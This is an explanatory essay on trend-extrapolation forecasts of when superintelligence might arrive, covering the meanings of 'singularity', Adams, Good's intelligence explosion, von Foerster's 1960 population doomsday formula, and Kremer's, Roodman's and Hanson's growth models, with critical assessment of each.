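# Arguments from history and technological trends for when superintelligence will arrive, and their critics

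## What it means to read a date off a long trend

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody knows when, or whether, people will build it. Some forecasters poll experts, and some compare computers with the brain. Others take something that has risen for a long time, such as world population, economic output or computing power, fit a curve to its history, and extend the curve into the future to estimate a date.

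In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says a superintelligence must beat the best human brains in fields that include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A program that plays unbeatable chess falls well short of this definition, and so does one that matches a good scientist. The definition covers only what a superintelligence can do and leaves open how anyone would build it.

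### The meanings of "singularity"

Writers on this subject often call the arrival of superintelligence "the singularity", a term that causes confusion because it means different things in mathematics and in forecasting. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula gives infinity. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gives the example of 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he contrasts it with 2^t, which climbs steeply but is finite at every moment, and points out that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for growth of the 2^t kind. In forecasting, a singularity is a time when change becomes too fast to foresee, which doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

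Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of "singularity" in use (*An overview of models of technological singularity*, 2009). One is literal infinity, which he says few people, if any, find plausible. Another, nearly opposite to the usual meaning, is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Most of the literature, though, focuses on accelerating change, an intelligence explosion (smarter systems building still smarter ones) and a limit of foresight, beyond which people today cannot predict what happens.

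These ideas are compatible in mild forms, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, argued that their strong forms conflict. Someone who believes that technology follows smooth curves can use Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will be like in 2099. But if smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, Yudkowsky objects, there is no reason for the trend to hold, because it was produced by human engineers working at human speed and much faster minds would now be doing the engineering. And if nobody can foresee what such minds will do, nobody can describe 2099 at all. A trend may therefore be good evidence about when superintelligence will arrive but poor evidence about anything later.

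### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the time the quantity takes to double (its doubling time) stays the same, about 35 years at 2% a year. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve (also called "logistic" or "sigmoid") starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

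A single equation covers the first three. Write X for the quantity and X′ for its rate of increase; then, in the form that Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge,

X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ fixes how strongly growth feeds on itself. With φ = 0 growth is linear, with φ = 1 it is exponential, and with any φ above 1 it is hyperbolic. The S-curve needs a second constant, the ceiling K: X′ = r(K − X)X, so that growth dies away as X nears K.

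All four curves in the table start at 100 and initially grow by 2% a year. The hyperbola has φ = 2, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 25 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 157 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 500 | 197 |
| 50 | 200 | 272 | infinite | 223 |
| 75 | 250 | 448 | no meaningful value | 284 |
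| 100 | 300 | 739 | no meaningful value | 331 |

After ten years the curves are within five units of one another, too close to tell apart if the figures are slightly unreliable. Forty years later one of them, the hyperbola, is infinite, because each of its doublings takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second 12½ and the third 6¼, so however many there are, they never add up to more than 50 years.

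A hyperbola therefore gives a date by itself, the point where it reaches infinity, whereas a forecaster using an exponential must bring in a threshold from elsewhere, such as an estimate of how much computing power a brain has. But misjudging φ by a few tenths can move the hyperbola's date by centuries. The curve reaches infinity 1/((φ − 1) × the starting growth rate) years from the start. At a starting rate of 2%, that is 50 years if φ is 2, 100 years if φ is 1.5, and 500 years if φ is 1.1.

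Some economists consider any φ other than exactly 1 absurd for the growth of knowledge, because a higher value implies infinite knowledge at a definite future date and a lower one implies that knowledge began from nothing at a definite past date. Sandberg replies that nobody has to assume a simple model holds for all time. A hyperbola might fit well for centuries and fail before its date. I think that is right about the models, and it means the date is the latest moment by which growth must have left the curve. Growth might leave it because of thinking machines, famine, or smaller families, and the equation doesn't show which.

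### From a curve to a forecast

Most forecasts of this kind follow the same steps, each of which needs its own assumption. The forecaster chooses a quantity, fits a curve to its past values, extends the curve, and takes some point on the extension as a sign of superintelligence.

Forecasters who choose a quantity to extrapolate assume that it tracks whatever will bring superintelligence about, and that figures for the distant past are good enough to use. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists very different candidates: intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic output, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, and the spacing of milestones in evolution and culture. Intelligence is the most directly relevant but the hardest to use, because it has no agreed unit. As Walsh notes, exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale,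 so "intelligence is growing exponentially" means little until somebody has defended a choice of scale. Population has a natural unit, which helps explain why forecasters use it even though its connection with AI is much looser.

A forecaster who fits the curve assumes that it belongs to the right family and that one process drove the trend from beginning to end. Steady growth at one rate followed by steady growth at a faster rate can look like continuous acceleration when viewed over a long enough period.

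Extending the curve assumes that the causes of past growth will persist, but they cannot all persist forever. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain room only in proportion to the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually exceeds that. New knowledge might also run out, if the number of useful facts is finite. These limits could be very far off, so knowing that growth must end is little help in judging whether it will end this century.

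A point on the curve gives a date for superintelligence only if the two go together, and they need not. Walsh expected in 2016 that AI would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but argued in the same article that it would probably not run away exponentially. Sandberg describes a model, which he takes from Yudkowsky, in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises by the same amount each year, without accelerating, until it passes human ability. People would still find this sudden, because they notice differences in intelligence mainly near their own level. So superintelligence could come without any explosive curve. An explosive curve in output or population could also bend for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

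### Adams, von Neumann and Good

The American historian Henry Adams went through most of these steps decades before anyone had a computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, Adams (1904) estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. An ocean steamer of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

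Adams had no coal figures from before 1820, and he said so. For the eighteenth century he simply assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years. Then he tried a different rule, in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the one before, and recommended it as "simple and convenient". He concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. The coal figures do not support that, because a century of ten-year doublings multiplies power by about a thousand, a large but finite increase. To predict unlimited power, Adams needed something like the rule of squares, which he had not taken from any data.

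Five years later, in a 1909 essay printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams used squares to produce dates. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A religious phase of 90,000 years was followed by a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would come next, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, which would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a hundred years longer, the end would come in about 2025 (the square root of 400 is 20, and the square root of 20 is about four and a half), a difference Adams considered negligible.

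The later date has given Adams a reputation for having predicted the present. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) credits him with predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. In his essay, those words describe the twentieth century as a whole. The year 2025 comes from a separate calculation about the length of phases, where it is the fallback date. That calculation has a worse defect than its dates, because its result depends on the unit of time. If the mechanical phase is counted as 3,600 months instead of 300 years, its square root is 60 months, so the electric phase lasts five years instead of seventeen and a half. The length of a historical phase can't depend on whether the historian counts in months or years. Adams also didn't know what would happen at the limit. He allowed for both a long stationary period and human control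 of cosmic forces, and he was writing about human thought throughout.

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's single sentence, written from memory, describes how things appeared and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines, though Eden calls it a forecast.

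Von Neumann knew history in extraordinary detail, and on the next page Ulam suggests that he formed his expectations by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematician's term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam judged most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and he was wrong. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into a barrier of safety, though not of progress itself, because industry had always had more territory to expand into and was now running out of it.

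The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines would take over the acceleration, which neither Adams nor von Neumann, as Ulam reports him, had done. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Sandberg and Walsh both quote the sentence without that condition.) Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Alan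 Turing expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

Good's argument is a conditional and does not depend on a trend. If a machine is good enough at designing machines, it can design better ones, which can then do the same work better. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement when AI does the research that produces better AI. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, which counts against his estimate of the date but not against the conditional. How fast the process could go depends on which parts of the work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that the software loop will be the fastest because training a new model takes less time than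 building a factory.

### Where the forecasters part

People have drawn six positions from this material. The first is that growth speeds up as humanity grows, because more people produce more ideas. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used roughly this reasoning in 1960 when they fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The economist Robin Hanson sees a few great jumps between eras of steady growth, and asks when the next jump is due. Others count milestones instead of people or goods and find the gaps between them shrinking towards a date, which Ray Kurzweil puts at 2045. A fourth group extends trends in computing and in AI itself, as Vernor Vinge did in 1993 when he expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Some economists and computer scientists disagree with all four, and hold that growth stays steady and that new technology,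 including AI, spreads slowly. The remaining critics deny that any curve fitted to long-run history can date superintelligence.

Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. That seems about half right. Whether ancient population and output figures show acceleration, and whether it was smooth or came in steps, is a question for archaeologists and statisticians. Whether AI can restart the acceleration that ended when richer families began having fewer children depends on what share of research work machines can do. The sides also disagree about whether anyone can tell, while a curve is still rising, when it will bend, and about how much more a forecaster must show to infer superintelligence from a rising curve, and catastrophe from superintelligence.

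## The view that growth speeds up as humanity grows

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough, but only one at a time can use a given plough. An idea also takes no more work to invent when a billion people will use it than when a thousand will. If each person has some small chance of a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. Better methods raise output, and for most of history the extra output fed more children, who grew up and had ideas of their own.

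Without this loop, growth would be exponential at best. If two villages each grow by 1% a year and ignore each other, their combined population also grows by 1%. If they copy each other's inventions, the pair grows faster than either did alone. The growth rate then rises with the total population, which makes growth hyperbolic.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), by a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, illustrates the effect with small numbers. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so over the next generation each input gains four units, rising from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold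 to 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49. If technology stays fixed at one unit, output goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, used this loop to calculate a date when the human population would become infinite. They began with the S-curve that biologists fit to fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, where each newcomer leaves less for the rest. They argued that people can communicate and therefore form coalitions, until humanity is in effect one player in a game against nature. The growth rate of such a population might rise with its size. They supposed that it rises as a power of the population N, which leads to a formula in which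 N becomes infinite at a finite time, and they looked for data to fit.

They found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, threw out any that seemed to be copied from another, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The estimates typically missed this curve by about 7%. With an exponent so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. In 1960 there were 67 years to go, so the next doubling would take 34 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that 8.

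The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on Friday 13 November, the birthday of the lead author, von Foerster. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* gives the birthday as part of his reason for choosing the day. The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, but the decade did come from the calculation. Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne, given the formula and the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

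The formula does less well when run backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is reasonable, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The engineers explained that their assumption that people communicate with one another loses its meaning that far back. This explanation is fair, but it means the formula holds only while the mechanism behind it does.

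They were arguing for birth control. They agreed with the optimists that technology, which had kept food supplies up with population for a hundred generations, would probably do so for three more. They therefore expected their great-great-grandchildren to have enough food but to "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family to just over two children.

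The table compares the formula with the population figures up to 1990 that the economist Kremer collected in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last actual figure, for 2026, comes from TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth over the next decade |
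|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.60% | 2.02% |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 | 2.38% | 1.81% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | | |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8.3 | | |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists with the earlier exchanges. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only in about 1993. By the start of 2025 the formula's figure was nearly twelve times the actual population.

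The growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula required much earlier, during the 1970s, after peaking at 2.1% in 1968. Population was about 12% ahead of the forecast by then, and its lead lasted until the 1990s. Anyone who checked the forecast only against total population would have kept trusting it for well over a decade after its mechanism had stopped working.

The birth rate fell as families grew richer and is now slightly under half its 1960 level, the cut the engineers had asked for. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

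When the date came, researchers met in Vienna for the Complexity Science Hub's two-day *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, organised by Victor Yakovenko of the University of Maryland. The programme covered the mathematics of singularities, doomsdays in religion and popular culture, and the social consequences of the coming population peak, which is nearly the opposite of the problem the conference was named after. Hindustan Times reports that participants also discussed superintelligent computers, killer robots, and whether warning of a catastrophe helps to prevent it. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer are good examples, because they led governments to act. The population forecast is a weaker example, because births would probably have fallen without an article in *Science*. Origo attributes the fall to better child survival, contraception and the move to cities.

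### Kremer's model and his islands

The engineers had simply assumed that growth rises with numbers. Kremer derived it from three assumptions. The first is that output depends on technology A and population p, on a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·p^α

with α below 1, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. The second comes from Thomas Malthus. If income per person rises above a certain level, population grows until income is back there, and if income falls below it, population shrinks. The land therefore supports as many people as technology allows, and when technology improves by 1%, population rises by 1/(1 − α)%. That is 3% if α is two thirds. The third assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate g·p. Putting these together gives

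growth rate of population = (g / (1 − α)) × p

In Kremer's model, the growth rate is proportional to population, as in the engineers' formula, so population reaches infinity at a finite date unless something intervenes. The model applies to the world as a whole, or to regions cut off from one another, but not to countries that can copy each other's technology. Kremer notes that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses technology invented by at least as many people.

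To test this, he divided the period from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and regressed the growth rate in each on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year. The fitted line gave almost exactly zero growth at zero population, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The 92% overstates the fit, because the enormous rise of the past two centuries dominates the calculation. When he gave long intervals more weight, the share fell to 62%, though the slope hardly changed.

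Growth was also speeding up before the industrial revolution. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% between the year 1 and 1600. The early numbers are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove the difference between the first two rates.

Even a perfect fit to the population record would not show that larger populations cause the acceleration. Inventions might lead to more inventions regardless of population size. Kremer calculated that for this explanation to match the record, technology would have to grow eight times as fast each time it doubled. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth had not sped up by anything close to that much.

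His other evidence comes from a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC the ice caps melted, and the rising sea covered the land bridges between several inhabited regions. If the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster technologically. The table gives his figures for about 1500, when European voyages reconnected them.

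| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 |

Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a means of making fire, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the probability of this order arising by chance would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that were still inhabited, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

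Those odds depend on every order being equally likely if population has no effect. That overstates the evidence for the theory, because a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could help its inhabitants regardless of the number of inventors. The sample of five regions is also very small.

The simplest form of the model also gets the amounts wrong. It reproduces the Old World's density in 1500 only if the feedback is about six times as strong as in the regression. At that strength, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the real figure, and if the equation is run past 1500, the Old World's population becomes infinite in the 1570s. Kremer suggests that the starting population may have been higher than he assumed, and that the Sahara divided the Old World more than he allowed for. The islands are decent evidence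 that more people produce more technology, but they can't establish the strength of the feedback, which determines the date.

### Roodman's random histories

World output did not slow down as much as population did, so someone who counts goods instead of people can still draw the hyperbola. In a technical companion to his essay, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted it to gross world product, the value of everything the world's people produce in a year. He considers output a better sign than population of a society's capacity to innovate. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars. The core of the model is

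growth rate = s·y^B

where y is output, s is a constant, and B is φ − 1 in the general growth equation from the previous section. Kremer's simple model has a B of 1.

Historical growth is uneven, and in a loop like this one, disturbances have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate, which delays everything that follows. Kremer's regression attached a separate random error to each interval's growth. Roodman points out that this is inconsistent, because such a rule for five-year steps implies a different rule for ten-year steps, and the historical figures come at very uneven intervals. Roodman's first two figures are 5,000 years apart, and his last two are nine years apart. He therefore added random shocks at every instant, with the mathematics used to price options. Informally, the growth rate becomes s·y^B + δ + ε, where δ represents steady losses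 as things wear out and people forget, and ε represents the random shock.

He also hoped the random shocks would make infinity avoidable, because a model with shocks produces many possible histories, some of which might never reach it. In a set of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one reached infinity before 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. The actual figures mostly fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a larger set of 10,000 simulations.

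The hope failed. The best fit gave a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In projections starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never did was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability is conditional on the equation being right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger.

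The date changes fairly little when the ancient figures are adjusted for possible errors. When Roodman scaled them all down by their estimated uncertainty, the median moved to 2050, and when he scaled them up it moved to 2043. Starting a million years ago and using annual data after 1950 gave 2060. Fitting the same model to population instead changed the date far more, to 2175.

The model fits recent data worst. For each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions. Output at all four dates since 1990 was at a low percentile, because growth had been slower and steadier than the model predicted from earlier data.

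### How much time is left

A few lines are enough to derive the rule, given earlier, for how long a hyperbola takes to reach infinity. Let r be the growth rate, s·y^B. When output rises by 1%, r rises by B%. Output is growing at the rate r, so r itself grows at the rate B·r, which means that

r′ = B·r²

It follows that 1/r falls by exactly B every year. When 1/r reaches zero, r is infinite, so

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

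With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, the model reaches infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which is around 2087 counting from 2026. At 1% growth it takes 182 years, close to the roughly 200 that AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gets from a different set of output figures.

The forty-year gap between 2087 and 2047 arises because the formula starts from how fast the economy is growing now, while Roodman's model starts from the economy's size and uses the growth rate that the long record implies for that size. For the world economy to be 28 years from infinity in 2019, with B at 0.55, it should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. It had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. The 2047 date therefore applies if growth quickly catches up with the rate implied by the long record, and the 2087 date applies if growth starts accelerating again from its present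 rate.

Both dates depend on growth accelerating again. On a true hyperbola, infinity gets a year closer every year. If growth instead stays at 3%, infinity always remains 61 years away. For population, the 1960 exponent and the peak growth rate of 2.1% put infinity 47 years away in 1968. Population growth has since halved, which doubles the remaining time to about 94 years.

Extrapolating from older periods also gives scattered dates. AI Impacts finds that the growth trend from the years 0 to 500 would have reached infinity some time between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 would reach it around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 would have reached it in the late twentieth century.

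Defenders of the hyperbola can answer that growth has stalled before and then sped up again. In Kremer's table the world had 360 million people in 1200 and 350 million in 1400, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. A forecaster in 1400 might well have declared the acceleration over, yet by 1800 there were 900 million people. The current slowdown has lasted fifty years, which is short by comparison. But disasters caused the medieval halt, and growth picked up again once they had passed. This time population growth has slowed because people became richer, as Kremer emphasises, and it is not obvious that more prosperity will reverse that.

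### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. His equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When he added a stock of them that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner, exhausted the stock and collapsed to nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people would presumably change their behaviour before then. The simulation does show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite wealth.

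Roodman infers from the infinities that an economy of this kind has no steady growth rate to settle at. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow built in the 1950s, settles at one only because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. When output feeds back into both, as it has over most of history, Roodman finds that steady growth practically never occurs, and the economy either grows ever faster or decays.

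Growth can speed up even when each new idea is harder to find than the last, because a growing economy can spend more on the search. In his illustrative economy, an exponent measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further progress. The exponent would have to be below −9 to remove the economy's tendency to explode, and he derives a value of about −3 from American data.

This is the most persuasive form of the hyperbolic view. It makes constant growth, rather than acceleration, the special case that needs explaining. But the argument requires every input to respond to output, and population, one of the most important inputs, has not responded in the old way since the 1960s. Richer societies no longer produce more people. They still spend more on research, which keeps part of the feedback loop going, and machines that could do researchers' work might restore the rest. Roodman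 therefore names AI as the most plausible route to another explosion.

That makes 2047 a poor estimate of when superintelligence will arrive. The output figures don't measure how close anyone is to building it. If the curve can resume only with advanced AI, then the date assumes that such AI arrives in time, and a forecaster needs other evidence that it will.

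## The view that growth comes in a few great jumps

Robin Hanson thinks the economy nearly always grows at a steady rate, and very occasionally moves to a rate more than a hundred times faster. He calls each era of steady growth a growth mode and counts three in human history: hunting, farming and industry. Growth within a mode is exponential, so the forecast depends on how long modes last and how much faster each one is than the one before.

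Hanson (2000) concluded in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that history "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, in which the economy would double in a matter of days.

### Two million years of output

Hanson began with a history of world output by the economist Brad DeLong, who had combined population estimates with a rule of thumb linking population growth to income. For the period before 10,000 BC, DeLong relied on forty-year-old speculations from a single source. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million people around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points and measures output in multiples of what one person needs for subsistence.

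The data are weak at both ends of the series. Two points cover the whole period before 10,000 BC. They come from anthropologists who said only that the genetic evidence did not let them reject exponential growth over that period, so the points hardly test whether the hunter population grew steadily. At the recent end, DeLong (1998) "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. This adds two doublings to the industrial era.

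### Fitting the modes

The simplest way to model a sequence of modes is to add up several exponentials. Someone with a large bank account at 1% interest and a tiny one at 10% will see total savings grow at about 1% for years, until the tiny account overtakes the large one and the total starts growing at about 10%. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson found that four such terms follow the output series with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004. (Whether smooth or stepwise models fit better once the poor quality of the data is taken into account is a separate dispute.)

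One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable era. Hanson suspected that it was there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to the bigger mode, and if a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The fitted value was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which Hanson explains by farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming.

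| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became the largest term | Doubling time, flexible fit | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the flexible fit, which needs only three modes. But both versions have the same number of adjustable constants, and the flexible one reduces the total squared error by just 8.5%. That is a weak basis for choosing between an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years and one that doubles every 6.3 years, and the choice greatly affects what follows.

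### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson adds an era before humans to have one more case to compare. Over the past 550 million years, the size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, as the largest animals grew heavier and brains grew larger relative to bodies. He concedes that brain growth is not growth in output, but includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a big enough brain.

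The last column of this table divides industry's 6.3 years by each past speed-up in turn.

| Mode (flexible fit) | Speed-up over the mode before | Output multiplied by | Next doubling time if the speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 150 times | about 480 | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | about 250 times | about 190 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | about 145 times | at least 590 by 2000 | 2.3 weeks |

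Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The plain sum gives a much less precise estimate. Its puzzling 58-year mode splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps, of about 15 times and 4 times, so the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. The idea that every mode is at least a hundred times faster than the last therefore holds in only one of the two fits.

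Hanson illustrated such a jump with one that first becomes noticeable in 2041. The growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by about 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. He doubts that such growth could last long. Even a much slower mode, doubling every two years, would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, and he expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades at most.

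Roodman points out that if the jumps continued forever, they would end in a mathematical singularity. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times faster than the last, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last 16 weeks, the next less than a day, and the one after that a few minutes. The durations of all the modes would add up to a finite time, as the ever-shorter doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. Hanson thinks it unreasonable to expect an endless series and asks only whether there will be one more jump.

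### How the paper gets a date

To estimate when the next jump will come, Hanson assumes that growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings. In the flexible fit, hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry becomes the largest term in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, so 7.6 doublings take just under 48 years and end in 2067. With 8.9 doublings the industry mode ends in 2075, and with 16, the number for animal brains, it ends in 2120. The phrase "within the next century" is based on these dates.

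Other ways of counting give different dates. Hanson also measured a mode by how far it raises total output. By that measure, industry had already raised output further by 2000 than either earlier human mode had. The next jump would have come in 1976 or 1996, or, if industry matches the brain era, will come in 2072. The plain sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Three of these dates had passed when Hanson published them, and the whole set spans about two centuries.

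The date when industry took over matters as much as the number of doublings. If industry took over in 1903 and doubles every 15 years, as in the simple calculation, the 7.6 doublings ended in 2017. If it took over in 2020 and output keeps doubling every 19 years, as it did between 2000 and 2019, the 7.6 doublings end in about 2164. Both calculations use Hanson's assumption about how long modes last.

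### Why an earlier essay said 2150

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, reached a date by an unrelated route that uses savings instead of growth modes. Investors normally accept a return of a few per cent a year, because that is roughly what it takes to make people wait for their money. Better technology then leads mostly to more saving, with little change in the rate of return. But people cannot save more than everything, and as saving nears its limit, better technology has to raise returns and growth instead. With Hanson's usual values, his equations reduce to

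growth of output = (p − n) × σ / (1 − σ)

where p is the 3% a year by which people discount the future and n is population growth. The savings fraction σ is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the return that investors keep for themselves. In 1995 n was 1.4% and σ was 68%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. At a σ of 90% growth would be 14%, and at 99% it would be 158%.

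Hanson estimated that σ was 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. It had been rising by 20 to 22 points a century, and at that pace it would reach 100% in about 145 to 160 years, or around 2150. He calculated these fractions from growth rates, not from records of saving, and the figure for 1750 rests on crude estimates for two countries. The same calculation for 2000 to 2019, when output grew by about 3.7% a year and population by about 1.2%, gives 67%. So σ has not risen since 1995, though twenty years is too short to refute such a trend.

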